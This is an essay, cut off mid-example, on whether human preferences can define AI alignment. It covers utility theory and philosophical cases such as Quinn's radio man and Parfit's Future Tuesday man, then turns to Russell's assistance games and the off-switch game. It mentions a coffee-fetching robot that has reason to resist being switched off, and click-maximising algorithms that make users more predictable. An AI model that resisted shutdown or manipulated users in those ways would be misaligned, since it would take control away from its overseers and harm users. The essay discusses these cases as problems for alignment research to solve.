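# Can human preferences set the standard for AI alignment?

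## What a preference is and how it could set a standard

AI alignment is the technical work of making AI systems act reliably in accordance with the values of one or more people. The phrase "human values" is too vague to build into a machine, so much of the field uses the more exact idea of a preference, which is a person's ranking of one option over another. On this approach, a well-aligned system gets people what they prefer. Critics object that people have reasons for their preferences, and that a good system should go by those reasons. Philosophers and economists debated this long before chatbots existed, and the debate is easiest to understand through an example. A woman with a chronic illness asks an AI assistant whether she should have a treatment that may cure her but will certainly make her miserable for a few months.

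The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a comparison in which a person or group ranks X above Y. This differs from a statement of fact, from a claim that X is better whatever anyone thinks, and from a word like "good", which applies to one thing at a time. The definition leaves open what kind of state the ranking is. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists three readings: a disposition to choose one option over the other, a liking for it, and an overall judgement in its favour. These can conflict. A patient may have cancelled two appointments for a treatment and hate the thought of it, yet judge that on balance it would be the better course. An assistant that learned her preferences from her calendar would conclude that she prefers to go untreated.

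Economists have argued about the readings since 1938, when Paul Samuelson proposed to define preferences by choices and drop mental states from the theory. In *Subjective total comparative evaluations* (2023), the philosopher Daniel Hausman restates his view that preferences in economics are overall judgements and cannot be reduced to choices. Erik Angner had already objected, in *What Preferences Really Are* (2018), that economics needs no explicit definition of the kind Hausman wants. That may be right for an economist who only has to forecast sales of the drug, but the designers of a medical assistant have to decide which of the woman's three answers counts, because the advice depends on it.

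A machine can compute with a person's preferences by using a utility function, which represents them by assigning numbers to outcomes. If only the order matters, any numbers will do, as long as the preferred outcome gets the higher one. Measuring how much she prefers one outcome to another requires a method devised by Frank Ramsey and later by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains the method with holiday destinations, but it can also be applied to illness. We can set being ill and untreated at 0, and being healthy without any treatment at 10. Both numbers are arbitrary, like the fixed points of a thermometer. We then ask her which gamble between those two outcomes is exactly as good as a certain cure through treatment. If she names a gamble with an 80 per cent chance of health, the cure, including months of misery,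 has a utility of 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the treatment lowers her utility by 2. If it lowers her utility by the same amount when it fails, being treated and still ill has a utility of −2.

These numbers only summarise her rankings. Unlike the "utility" of nineteenth-century economists, they do not measure pleasure. Comparing them with another patient's numbers requires a further assumption.

### Three meanings of "derived"

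Preferentism is a family of views that treat preferences as the basic measure of human values, rational choice and AI alignment. Critics often object that preferences cannot be basic because people derive them from something else. This objection can mean three things, and critics do not always say which they mean.

It can mean that some preferences follow from others. Suppose the woman wants health for its own sake, which makes her preference for health intrinsic. Her preference for the treatment is instrumental, because she wants it only for what she believes it leads to. She believes she has a 0.6 chance of health with the treatment and a 0.1 chance without it.

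| Option | Chance of health | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0.1 | 0.1 × 10 = 1 |
| Treatment, as she first believes | 0.6 | 0.6 × 10 − 2 = 4 |
| Treatment, after a new trial | 0.25 | 0.25 × 10 − 2 = 0.5 |

Treatment scores 4 and going without scores 1, so she prefers treatment. Then she reads about a new trial that puts the chance of a cure at 0.25. Treatment now scores 0.5, going without still scores 1, and her preference reverses. (The two options tie at a chance of 0.3.) Health still adds 10 and being treated still subtracts 2, so what she wants for its own sake has not changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the everyday example of someone who prefers fluoride toothpaste because she believes fluoride prevents cavities, and who may well abandon the preference when she stops believing it.

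The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that changes in information, prices and income explain even addiction, fashion and the effects of advertising, while underlying preferences stay fixed. If so, every change of preference would resemble the woman's. That seems too strong, because a child who outgrows a favourite game has not usually learned a new fact about it.

Expected utility theory fully covers the step from intrinsic to instrumental preferences. According to the theory, a rational person picks the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. The calculation uses her probabilities and utilities to rank her options, without evaluating the utilities themselves. The philosopher Johanna Thoma, in an entry on decision theory, notes that many people read the theory as an account of taking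 the appropriate means to one's ends, whatever they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the subject calls this a "minimal account of rationality", one that sets aside the question of which desires are appropriate.

That leaves out a lot, as a second patient shows. He wants to be ill for its own sake, and puts illness at 10 and health at 0. On the original odds, treatment has a 0.4 chance of leaving him ill, and undergoing it subtracts 2, so it scores 2. Going without treatment scores 9. Under the theory, he should stay away from the doctor, by the same reasoning that first sent the woman to one. The theory does exclude some combinations of preferences. A person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and who will pay a little for each swap, can end up with what he started with and less money. The man who wants to be ill doesn't have this problem, because his preferences are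 consistent.

"Derived" has a different meaning when the subject is where intrinsic preferences come from. If asked why health matters so much to her, the woman might talk about earning her own living or not depending on her sister. She would be naming values (the concepts by which people evaluate things, such as independence or friendship) and giving reasons (considerations that count in favour of an act or attitude). Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hold that people construct their preferences from values and reasons, and that a ranking alone leaves these out. If a new drug would make her well but tie her to her sister's house for good, an assistant that had only the number 10 for health could not predict that she would hate the idea.

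This is a claim about psychology, and the evidence for it is mixed. Food preferences seem to depend a good deal on habit, and the way a question is framed affects what people say they prefer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an account on which the reasons people cite are often rationalisations of a preference they already had. The woman might have formed her preference first and cited independence afterwards to justify it.

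The boldest meaning is that preferences are subject to reasons, so even an intrinsic preference can be mistaken. On this view, there is something wrong with a man who wants to be ill, even if he has made no error of fact or logic. Followers of David Hume disagree. They hold that people can criticise a preference only if it rests on a false belief or conflicts with other preferences. Some add that a belief is supposed to fit the world and is at fault when it doesn't, whereas a desire is a push to make the world fit it, so it can't be wrong in the same way. Some of their opponents reply that preferences are themselves a kind of belief about what is good. Others base the criticism on what people prefer to want. For example, an addict who would rather not want cigarettes can criticise his craving on that basis. But this gives no grounds for criticising a man who is glad to want illness, so his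 case tests whether reasons can count against a preference regardless of what the person wants.

Few people dispute the instrumental claim. The psychological claim can be true while the claim about mistakes is false, since a taste that comes from someone's upbringing isn't defective for that reason. The claim about mistakes can also hold without the psychological one, since a craving that came from nowhere might still be bad to act on. In what follows, a derivative preference is one that a person both has because of values or reasons and can be criticized for in light of them.

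When Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that expected utility theory is not a complete guide to conduct, they use the word "derivative" and refer back to their account of how people construct preferences. That account alone is not enough to establish their conclusion. They could reply with a point from their note on psychology, that reasons can justify what people do even when reasons did not cause it. But this claim about justification needs its own argument, which starts with whether a desire gives any reason to act on it.

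### Evidence, part or source

A normative standard is a criterion for judging whether conduct or an outcome is right, good or acceptable. Preferences could play more than one role in such a standard. Suppose the chance of a cure really is 0.6, and the woman understands this but still says no.

Her refusal may be evidence that the treatment would be worse for her than the averages suggest, since she knows how badly she took the last course of drugs and what a lost summer would mean to her. Other evidence can outweigh her refusal, and if the assistant already had every relevant fact about her, her preference would add nothing. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues likewise treat the comparisons people make when they rate chatbot answers as data from which a machine can learn some approximation of a standard.

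Getting what she prefers may instead itself be part of what is good. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* (2025) describes theories on which people are well off to the extent that their preferences are satisfied. It contrasts them with objective list theories, on which goods such as health, education and friendship make a life better whether or not the person wants them. Someone who holds a preference theory of welfare can also think that fairness matters, so that satisfying preferences is only one part of the good. On a mixed view, her refusal would count for something even against her health, and it would still count if the assistant knew all the facts.

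Her preference may instead be the source of the standard. The treatment is then bad for her, and recommending it is wrong, only because she prefers to go without it, so her preference cannot be mistaken. Preferentialism, the ethical view that only the satisfaction of individual preferences has value in itself, is close to this position.

Preferences are hardest to defend as the source of the standard, and the usual defence is to improve them first. Few philosophers think that satisfying just any preference makes a person better off. Many appeal to informed preferences, which are what she would prefer if she had full information, were calm and made no errors of reasoning. Nobody has an easy way to work these out from her actual preferences and circumstances. If other people correct her preferences for her, they may simply be overruling her.

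Even with full information, she might refuse the treatment so that a younger patient can have the last available course. Satisfying that preference honours something she cares about, but it is odd to say it makes her better off. Hausman makes a similar distinction in *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare*. He mostly defends economists who use preferences to explain and predict what people do, but he criticises attempts to define welfare in terms of preferences.

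There are still strong reasons to consult her and give great weight to her answer. An assistant that does not follow her ranking has to follow someone else's, and the decision is about her body and her summer. The economist Vilfredo Pareto turned to preferences around 1900 partly because nobody could measure pleasure accurately, and nobody today has an agreed measure of independence or friendship either. But these reasons do not show that her answer is correct because she gave it. Her right to refuse is a separate matter, since a doctor must respect a competent patient's refusal even when he thinks it is a mistake.

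### The four preferentist theses

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues break preferentism in AI down into four theses:

1. Human behaviour is roughly a matter of maximising the satisfaction of preferences, and a utility or reward function can represent those preferences.
2. To be rational is to maximise expected utility, and engineers should design and analyse AI systems by that standard.
3. An AI system aligned with one person acts so as to satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible.
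4. An AI system aligned with many people acts so as to satisfy their aggregate preferences as far as possible.

They call this a cluster of views and say that most approaches to alignment assume at least two of the four. A person can hold some of these views without the others. For example, a researcher might model people as maximisers because the model predicts well, but think it doesn't show what a machine should do for them.

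The thesis about behaviour allows for error. In the model that alignment researchers use most, known as Boltzmann rationality, the probability of a choice is proportional to exp(β × expected utility), where β stands for how reliably the person picks the better option. Given the woman's scores of 4 and 1, the probability that she chooses treatment is about 95 per cent when β is 1, 57 per cent when β is 0.1, and 50 per cent when β is 0. A system can also use the formula in reverse to estimate what she wants from what she does. The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that she is trying to do well by her own standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that behaviour alone cannot rule out that a person has the reverse preferences and acts to frustrate them. Nobody believes this about the patient, but ruling it out requires a prior assumption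 about people that her choices do not supply.

As a standard of rationality, expected utility theory requires complete preferences, meaning that for any two options, a person must prefer one or hold them equally good. Suppose the only effective treatment would lengthen the woman's life but destroy her singing voice. She may be unable to rank having the treatment against going without it. If she thought the two equally good, adding a small bonus to one, such as a free taxi home, would make her prefer it. The bonus would not settle her choice, so her preferences are incomplete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists goods that people cannot measure against each other as one of four major challenges to the theory.

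Defenders answer that someone with such gaps in her preferences can be exploited through a series of trades, each of which she finds acceptable, that together leave her worse off. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply, following Elliott Thornley, that she can avoid this by never accepting an option worse than one she has already turned down. The reply looks sound, and it matters for what a machine should do, because a system that gives every outcome a number will steer her towards one of two options even when she has no preference between them yet.

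Aggregation has a mathematical argument behind it, a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. Suppose that every person and the AI system all obey the axioms of expected utility theory, and that the system prefers one option to another whenever everybody does. Then, given shared beliefs about the probabilities, its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs:

U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

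The theorem does not specify the weights, which can change the decision. Suppose two patients want a course of treatment that only one can have. It would raise the woman's score from 1 to 4, a gain of 3. The man has the same utilities but only a 0.5 chance of a cure, so his score would rise from 1 to 3, a gain of 2. Simple addition gives the treatment to her. But multiplying all his numbers by ten would represent his preferences just as well, and his gain would then be 20, which gives the treatment to him. Harsanyi argued for equal weights because an impartial judge should imagine an equal chance of being each person affected. That is a respectable moral argument, but it presupposes a common scale for the two patients, which their separate rankings do not provide.

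Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue persuasively that expected utility theory may turn intrinsic preferences into instrumental ones, but offers no guidance on why and how to value human and animal lives, or on when a democracy may give up equality for efficiency. They regard preferences as derivative, so they want people to settle such questions by reasoning about values, and AI systems to follow standards that fit their roles. A preferentist can reply that people also have preferences about lives and equality, and that a system could ask about them. The answers would be informative, but it is disputed whether they could also settle what a life is worth or what a fair division is. Eight cases test the claim that they could. The first is a thought experiment about a man with a strong urge and no apparent reason for it.

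## The man who turns on radios, and whether a desire gives a reason

In "Putting rationality in its place", an essay in his collection *Morality and Action* (1993), the American philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on every radio he sees. The essay belongs to an old dispute about whether moral thought is fundamentally a matter of beliefs, which can be true or false, or of feelings, desires and preferences, which can't. Quinn argued that philosophers who start from desires are wrong to assume that wanting a thing can by itself make it sensible to pursue it.

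When the man sees a silent radio, he tries, other things being equal, to turn it on. He doesn't want to hear music, news or anything else, and his state consists only of this disposition. Smithies and Weiss add, in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, that his behaviour depends on what he believes and what else he wants, so it isn't a reflex. He will go into a room if he thinks there is a radio inside, but not if he thinks someone has wired it up with explosives. They also specify that the thought of a playing radio does not please him.

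His odd state explains why he reaches for the switch. Quinn wanted to know whether anything counts in favour of reaching for it, even slightly, when the radio is close by and turning it on costs nothing. He thought not, and he built an argument on that answer:

1. The man's state is a disposition to turn on radios and nothing else.
2. That state gives him no reason to turn one on.
3. On a common view, a desire is simply a state that combines with beliefs to move a person to act. The man's state is then a desire, and it differs from a desire for dinner only in its object.
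4. If the disposition alone gives him no reason, it gives none to the person who wants dinner either.
5. People usually do have some reason to do what they want, so something else must supply it. Quinn's candidate is the good that they see in what they want.

Someone who wants dinner normally thinks that the food will taste good or end her hunger. Without that thought, her pull towards the kitchen would be much like the man's pull towards the radio. If Quinn is right, ordinary desires matter because of the good people see in what they want, and a record of what people are disposed to choose leaves out what makes their choices sensible.

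Quinn gave no argument for the second step, but Smithies and Weiss offer one. They hold that, in the sense of "reason" that bears on whether an act is rational, a person has a reason only if it would be rational for her to believe, on reflection, that she has it. Suppose the man asks himself why he turns on radios. He doesn't feel like listening, he doesn't enjoy flicking the switch, and nobody benefits. The fact that he keeps doing it doesn't count in favour of doing it. He would conclude that he has no reason, and on their principle he is right. They compare him with a patient, imagined by the philosopher Ned Block, whose unconscious vision gives him reliable beliefs about objects in his blind field. Until the patient learns that these beliefs are reliable, he has no reason to believe what he is inclined to believe. The argument won't persuade a Humean who thinks that a disposition does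 count in favour of an act, since he denies that the man would find no reason on reflection.

The third step is easier to resist. Smithies and Weiss agree with Quinn about the radio man but reject Quinn's conclusion. In their view, a desire gives a reason because it is a disposition to feel attracted to something. The radio man has no such disposition, so he has no desire. Someone who does feel attracted to a thing has a reason to pursue it, even if she doesn't believe it is good. People can feel drawn to things they know are worthless. Attraction also differs from compulsion. A person with an irresistible urge to vomit feels that it is going to happen, but the prospect doesn't appeal to her.

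This is probably the best answer a defender of preferences can give. But the defender must then treat a preference as a liking and no longer as a disposition to choose, which is the reading an observer can most easily check.

### Seeing something in favour of it

T. M. Scanlon used Quinn's case in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) to argue that a bare urge is not what people ordinarily mean by a desire. *Pain for Objectivists* (Sobel 2005) sets out Scanlon's alternative, the "directed-attention" sense of desire. A person has a desire in this sense when her attention keeps returning to considerations that seem to her to count in favour of something. For example, a woman who wants a new car keeps thinking about how quiet and roomy it would be, while the radio man has no such thoughts about radios.

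Quinn believed that a desire could make an act sensible once it included a thought of this kind. Scanlon disagreed, because a person can have the thought and reject it. The woman may have worked out that her old car will do for another five years and still keep thinking about the new one. If the new car is safer, its safety gives her a reason to buy it, whether or not the advertisements tempt her. Being tempted gives her no reason to buy it if its only advantage is a badge that she has already decided doesn't matter. Scanlon allowed that simply feeling like doing one thing rather than another might sometimes be a reason, but he called such cases "special" and "rather trivial".

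Scanlon's view therefore gives preferences a smaller role than Quinn's does. Quinn thought the good that a person sees in something can make it rational for her to pursue it. Scanlon thought the reason to pursue it lies in the features of the thing itself, and that a desire at most draws her attention to them.

A Humean can also dispute the verdict on the radio man. In *Slaves of the Passions* (2007), Mark Schroeder warned against trusting people's confidence when they say there is "no reason" to do something. Most people would say there is no reason to walk to work backwards, although it would exercise some neglected muscles. They mean that there is no reason worth mentioning. The radio man may likewise have a reason so slight that people naturally deny it exists. Smithies and Weiss apply the same idea to Donald Davidson's man who feels a yen to drink a can of paint. They say he has a reason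 to drink it, but the prospect of being very sick far outweighs that reason. Jonathan Dancy disagrees about such cases, arguing that wanting to do something silly doesn't make it any less silly.

Schroeder's reply works well for a faint urge. But suppose the man would cross the city and miss his daughter's concert to turn on one more radio. If the weight of a reason depended on the strength of the desire behind it, he would have a strong reason to go. Schroeder denies that weight simply follows strength, and gives a more complicated account of where weight comes from. A system that maximises preference satisfaction can't separate the two in this way, because a utility function represents how much a person will risk or give up for an outcome, and this man will give up a great deal to turn on a radio.

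### Pain on a Tuesday

*Reasons and Persons* (1984), by Derek Parfit, describes a man who is harder for a Humean to explain away, because most of what he cares about is normal. He cares about all his future pleasures and pains except those that will fall on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain next Wednesday, even though he knows how much the agony will hurt and knows that when Tuesday comes he will care about it as much as anyone would.

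Parfit used cases like this against the view that all reasons come from desires. Sobel (2011), in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, examines the argument Parfit called decisive. Parfit argued that everyone has a reason now to avoid future agony, and that a theory that grounds reasons in desires cannot account for this, since a person might not care now about the agony to come. He concluded that all such theories are false.

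Sobel accepts that people have these reasons. He suggests that a Humean can account for them by counting the desires a person will have later. When Tuesday comes, the man will badly want the pain to stop, and that future desire can give him a reason today. Parfit said that anyone who appeals to future desires has already moved to a theory based on value. Sobel finds this an odd use of the words, and he seems to be right, because a theory based on future desires is still based on desires. But the man gives his future wishes about Tuesdays no weight. The theorist supplies the principle that they count anyway, and it does not follow from any preference the man has now.

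Sharon Street defended the eccentric more boldly in her paper *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, arguing that he looks irrational mainly because people have not imagined him in enough detail. In *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), her critic Richard Chappell summarises the two ways she fills in the story.

In Parfit's version, the man's concern for his pain returns at midnight on Monday. His earlier self books the operation, and his Tuesday self tries to cancel it. It is almost as if another person took over the body once a week, so it is unclear whether the earlier self is being irrational or is wronging someone else.

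In the second version, the man is indifferent to Tuesday pain even on Tuesdays. Street calls him Indy and supposes that some strange evolutionary history has given him a weekly cycle. On Tuesdays he feels detached from pain, as a Buddhist monk might on hot coals, staying calm and not suffering in the ordinary way. So it would make good sense for him to book the dentist for a Tuesday.

Chappell objects that Indy is responding to a difference in how the pain feels. Locked in a dungeon without a calendar, Indy could tell it was Tuesday by noticing that he had stopped minding pain. Chappell proposes a choice that separates the day from the feeling. Indy can have moderate suffering on Wednesday, or intense suffering on Tuesday after being tricked into believing it is Wednesday, so that his detachment doesn't help him. If he picks Wednesday, he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, and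 if he picks Tuesday, he no longer looks reasonable.

The test is good, and it shows that Street's calm Indy can't make the original preference look sane. But it doesn't prove that a man who picks Tuesday is irrational. Chappell relies on readers finding him irrational, and a determined Humean can reply that the man is very strange but consistent and well informed. To answer that, the man's critics would have to say that the day of the week is the wrong sort of thing to care about when choosing between pains.

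### The trouble with ice cream

Anyone who thinks that every preference derives from reasons has to explain a preference for chocolate ice cream over strawberry. Two customers may know all the same facts about the flavours, yet one has more reason to order chocolate and the other has more reason to order strawberry, because they like different flavours. Neither has made a mistake. Schroeder made the same point with a party where there will be dancing, which gives Ronnie a reason to go but gives Bradley none, because only Ronnie likes to dance.

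Sobel uses the ice cream case to argue against Parfit and Scanlon, who hold that desires never, or almost never, provide reasons. They reply that the reason to order chocolate is that you will enjoy it. Sobel considers two accounts of enjoyment. On the first, it is a distinctive feeling, recognisable by what it is like, as pins and needles are. But a person could have that feeling and dislike it, and it would be very odd to tell him that he still had a reason to seek it out. On the second, an experience counts as enjoyable because the person wants it while having it, so the explanation depends on a desire after all. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick looked for a quality that all pleasant feelings share and found only their relation to desire.

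Scanlon accepted that an experience is pleasant only if the person wants it as it happens. But he thought her wanting it changes what the experience is like, and that the whole experience, including this change, gives her a reason to seek it. Suppose that liking the taste of chocolate adds a glow to it. Sobel asks whether she has to like the glowing taste for it to be a pleasure. If she doesn't, an experience she dislikes could count as a pleasure and give her a reason to seek it. If she does, another person could have exactly the same glowing taste, dislike it, and have no reason to seek it, so the liking still makes the difference. The argument is strong, but it assumes that two people could have exactly the same experience while only one of them liked it, which Scanlon could deny.

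Parfit's position is more awkward. He complained that theories based on desire are "built on sand", because they rest every reason on desires that nobody has any reason to have. Yet he also held that liking or disliking a sensation is neither rational nor irrational, and that these likings and dislikes make an experience pleasant or painful. As Sobel points out, Parfit's own account of why someone should order chocolate rests on a liking that she has no reason to have. So it seems that a liking can give someone a reason even if she has no reason for the liking itself.

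Two replies try to limit what Sobel's argument shows. Tanyi (2011), in *Sobel on Pleasure, Reason, and Desire*, defends the principle that desires are based on reasons and pass them on without adding to them, and tries to show that it also covers the liking of sensations. Chris Heathwood grants that pleasure should be understood in terms of desire, but denies that desires themselves provide reasons in the relevant way. On his view, the woman should order chocolate because it would give her pleasure, and although that pleasure partly consists in wanting something, the want is not her reason. Ruth Chang similarly warned against assuming that whatever accompanies a reason must itself be one. Sobel agrees that this would be a mistake but says he never made it. He objects that his opponents still have no account of pleasure that leaves out desire and still makes it plain that pleasure gives reasons.

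Heathwood's reply may rescue the theory that reasons come from value, but it doesn't rescue the claim that all preferences derive from reasons. Her preference for ordering chocolate can rest on a reason, since she expects to enjoy it, and a friend can criticise it if she has forgotten that this shop's chocolate is awful. But her liking for the taste as she eats it rests on no further reason, and that liking is also a preference in one ordinary sense of the word. A standard that considered only reasons and ignored what people happen to like would give wrong answers about choices such as which ice cream to order.

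It is less clear how far the lesson extends. Sobel suggests that likings have authority in matters of taste because the taster knows exactly what she is judging. If so, other desires should have similar authority when a person properly understands the thing she desires. Sobel later calls his view the "Modest Claim": such well-informed attitudes carry some weight but needn't be decisive. This is believable for choices about holidays and wallpaper, but less convincing for the choice of a public policy, which mostly affects people whose experience the chooser will never share.

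### Whether consistency is enough

Humeans who defend strange preferences usually still want to criticise inconsistent ones. In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), the philosopher John Broome distinguishes two versions of their view. An extreme Humean holds that no preference can be irrational, not even preferring the destruction of the world to the scratching of your finger. A moderate Humean agrees about single preferences but requires them to be consistent with one another, which rules out preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Broome argues that the moderate position is unstable.

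The ice cream shop will do to show why. A customer picks chocolate when the choice is chocolate or vanilla. He picks vanilla over strawberry, and strawberry over chocolate. His preferences seem to go round in a circle. But he denies it, and says that his critics have described his options too crudely. To him, strawberry when he could have had vanilla is a different thing from strawberry when he could have had chocolate. Described his way, his preferences are:

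- chocolate, having turned down vanilla, over vanilla, having turned down chocolate
- vanilla, having turned down strawberry, over strawberry, having turned down vanilla
- strawberry, having turned down chocolate, over chocolate, having turned down strawberry

That makes six outcomes and three preferences, and no outcome appears twice, so the preferences no longer form a circle. If people may divide up outcomes however they like, they can remove any circle of this kind in the same way, and the consistency requirement no longer excludes anything. Even the warning that such a customer will pay for a series of swaps and end up where he started depends on counting the chocolate at the end as the same outcome, apart from the lost money, as the chocolate at the beginning.

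Sometimes the finer description is fair. A dinner guest who takes a slice of cake when two are left but declines when there is only one isn't being inconsistent, because taking the last slice would be rude. She differs from the customer in the shop because rudeness is worth caring about, whereas it is hard to see why anyone should care which flavour stayed in the tub. Broome concluded that consistency requirements have content only if some differences between outcomes don't justify a preference, so that rationality requires people to be indifferent to them. But a moderate Humean denies that rationality can require or forbid any single preference taken by itself.

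The Humean's natural answer is to let the customer's own preferences decide. If he doesn't care which flavour he turned down, the two strawberries are the same outcome and he is inconsistent by his own standards. Most people whose choices run in a circle would admit this. But if he insists that he does care, no choice could show whether he is telling the truth. Nobody can offer him a choice between strawberry after refusing vanilla and strawberry after refusing chocolate, because putting both on the menu changes what he is refusing. A Humean who takes preferences to be likings or judgements could still ask him, but one who defines them by choices has no way to tell.

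*Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2017) replies that Broome's argument does not refute moderate Humeanism. Decision theory assumes that the description of a problem captures everything relevant to the person, and it provides no test of whether that description is legitimate. This is a fair defence of decision theory, but it doesn't answer Broome's question. An engineer who lists the possible outcomes for a machine has to decide whether agony on a Tuesday and agony on a Wednesday are one outcome or two. Either list is compatible with the axioms. If the engineer lists two, Parfit's man can be consistent, and nothing in the theory shows that adding the second outcome was a mistake.

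### When reasons do not rank the options

Reasons can also fail to settle decisions that matter far more than ice cream. Suppose a woman has to choose between training as a nurse and training as a carpenter. She has spent a month working at each and thought hard about both, and neither seems better to her. But the two careers can't be equally good. Nursing with an extra £500 a year is clearly better than nursing without it, so if the careers were equal, the bonus would make nursing better than carpentry. It doesn't, just as the free taxi didn't settle the choice for the patient who might lose her singing voice.

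Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. In symbols, let N be nursing, N⁺ the better-paid version and C carpentry, and write ≻ for "is better than" and ~ for "is exactly as good as":

N⁺ is better than N, so if N and C were equally good, N⁺ would also be better than C. But N⁺ is not better than C, so N and C are not equally good.

Since neither was better to begin with, the three usual verdicts (better, worse and equal) all fail. No single utility function can represent her preferences, because any two numbers are either equal or unequal. Unequal numbers would give her a preference between the two careers, and equal ones would let the £500 tip the balance. A set of utility functions does better. Suppose she can reasonably put more weight either on working with people or on making things:

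| Career | More weight on people | More weight on making things |
|---|---|---|
| Nursing | 10 | 7 |
| Nursing with £500 more | 10.1 | 7.1 |
| Carpentry | 8 | 9 |

She prefers one option to another only when it scores higher in both columns. The better-paid nursing job scores higher than the original in both, but carpentry scores higher than either nursing job in one column and lower in the other. A small rise therefore doesn't make her prefer nursing to carpentry, but a large enough one would. If each further £500 adds another 0.1, nursing scores higher than carpentry in both columns once the rise exceeds £10,000.

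Sceptics suggest instead that one career may really be better for her though she can't tell which, or that "better" may be too vague to settle the question. Ignorance surely explains some hard choices, since a month on a ward reveals little about thirty years of nursing. But she could know in detail what each life would be like and still have no scale on which to weigh the company of patients against the pleasure of making a good table. Chang argued in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) that two such options can be "on a par", meaning that they are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equal.

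A Humean can easily describe the woman as someone who has no preference yet. Those who derive preferences from reasons have more trouble explaining her preference once she has chosen. Suppose she takes up nursing and within two years would not consider leaving. Her reasons made nursing and carpentry equally sensible choices, so they can't fully explain why she now prefers nursing. Joseph Raz generally holds that there is a reason for every desire, but he allows for cases like this. Sobel quotes his remark that "our wants become relevant when reasons have run their course".

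Chang gives people a more active role in *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will* (2013) and *Hard Choices* (2017). She suggests that when the reasons a person finds in her situation don't settle a choice, she can create a new reason for one option by committing herself to it. If the woman commits herself to nursing, she gains a reason to be a nurse that she lacked before, and it can make nursing the right choice for her. Had she committed herself to carpentry instead, carpentry would have become the right choice.

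Chang limits the power to create reasons by committing to cases in which the other reasons have run out, so that people can't give themselves reasons for just anything. The radio man, for example, could not use a commitment to outweigh his daughter's concert. Chang does think that some desires give reasons, and Heathwood describes her as holding a hybrid theory. A Humean may still say that a commitment is just a strong and lasting preference. But a commitment is something a person does, whereas a craving comes over her whether she likes it or not. This difference matters to anyone who advises her, because an adviser that broke the deadlock by picking a number for each career would get her into a job but deprive her of the chance to make the choice her own.

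### If the Humean is right, and if the Humean is wrong

If the Humean is right, no preference is mistaken in itself, and both the radio man and Parfit's man have some reason to do as they prefer. But on this view a person's reasons come from that person's own desires. The radio man's urge gives him a reason to turn on radios, but gives his neighbour none unless the neighbour cares about him. To conclude that an AI system ought to satisfy his preferences, or that engineers ought to build one that does, we need a further moral claim about how people's preferences bear on what others should do. The theory also leaves open which differences between outcomes should appear in the list, and whether the preferences a person has today or those he will have on Tuesday should count when they conflict. A preferentist can defend answers to all of these questions, but he will need arguments that the preferences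 themselves don't supply.

If the Humean is wrong, some preferences provide no reason at all, however strong they are, and a standard that counts every preference by its strength will count some that don't matter. Most preferences would still deserve attention, because most people who want something have seen some good in it. Tastes would still count too. A liking for chocolate matters even though there is no reason behind it, which refutes the claim that every preference derives from reasons. The choice between careers would still be the woman's to make, because the reasons don't rank one above the other, even for an adviser who understands them perfectly. And a person can be mistaken about what is worth doing and still be entitled to do it, at least when he is only turning on his own radios in his own house.

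The cases count most strongly against the idea that a disposition to choose something is enough to give a reason for it. A machine that learned only from behaviour might at first mistake the radio man for a music lover. It could tell them apart by offering each a radio without a loudspeaker, which the radio man would switch on and the music lover would leave alone. But if it had no way to find out what either of them saw in a radio, it would record that the man prefers radios to be on for its own sake, and start buying him more radios.

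## Russell's machine that aims only at satisfying human preferences

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, wants engineers to build machines that learn what people prefer from what people do, and that pursue nothing else. He set out the idea in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). His short paper *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* reduces it to three principles:

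1. The machine has only one objective, which is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible.
2. At first it is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. What it learns about them comes ultimately from human behaviour.

Russell uses "preferences" to mean a person's ranking of whole futures, and of gambles between them, so they cover everything from her choice of pizza to the survival of humanity. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) also defines behaviour broadly, to include commands, requests, permissions, inaction, and even the artefacts and social structures that people have produced. A machine that learned from all of this would know more about the radio man than one that only watched him, because it could ask him what the radios were for.

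### Goals that nobody can write down

Most AI systems follow what Russell calls the standard model, in which engineers specify an objective and the machine finds the best way to achieve it. This works well for chess, where the rules define winning, but badly for recommending medical treatment, because nobody can list in advance everything that patients, families and taxpayers care about. Russell compares the engineer to someone with three wishes from a genie, who always uses the third to undo the first two. His real example is social media companies, which set their algorithms to maximise clicks. He argues that such algorithms learn to make users more predictable instead of just showing them what they like.

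A capable machine with a fixed objective also has a reason to stop people from interfering. For example, a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to resist being switched off, even if it has no survival instinct, because it can't fetch the coffee once it's off.

Russell's remedy is to have the machine pursue people's objectives while remaining unsure what they are. This uncertainty changes the machine's behavior only if it can learn more. If an act may be worth 10 or −10 to a robot's owner, and the robot can't find out which, it will use the average. Russell and his colleagues model the learning as an assistance game, in which a person and a robot have the same payoff but only the person knows what it depends on. The robot starts with a probability for each possibility and revises these as it watches the person, who can choose her actions to teach it.

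### The off switch

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, used a game of this kind to work out when a robot would let a person switch it off. Suppose a household robot is clearing a widow's attic and finds a box of papers. Throwing the box out is worth 10 to her if it contains clutter and −10 if it contains letters she would miss. The robot puts the chance of clutter at 0.6. It can throw the box out without asking, switch itself off, or tell her its plan and wait to see whether she stops it:

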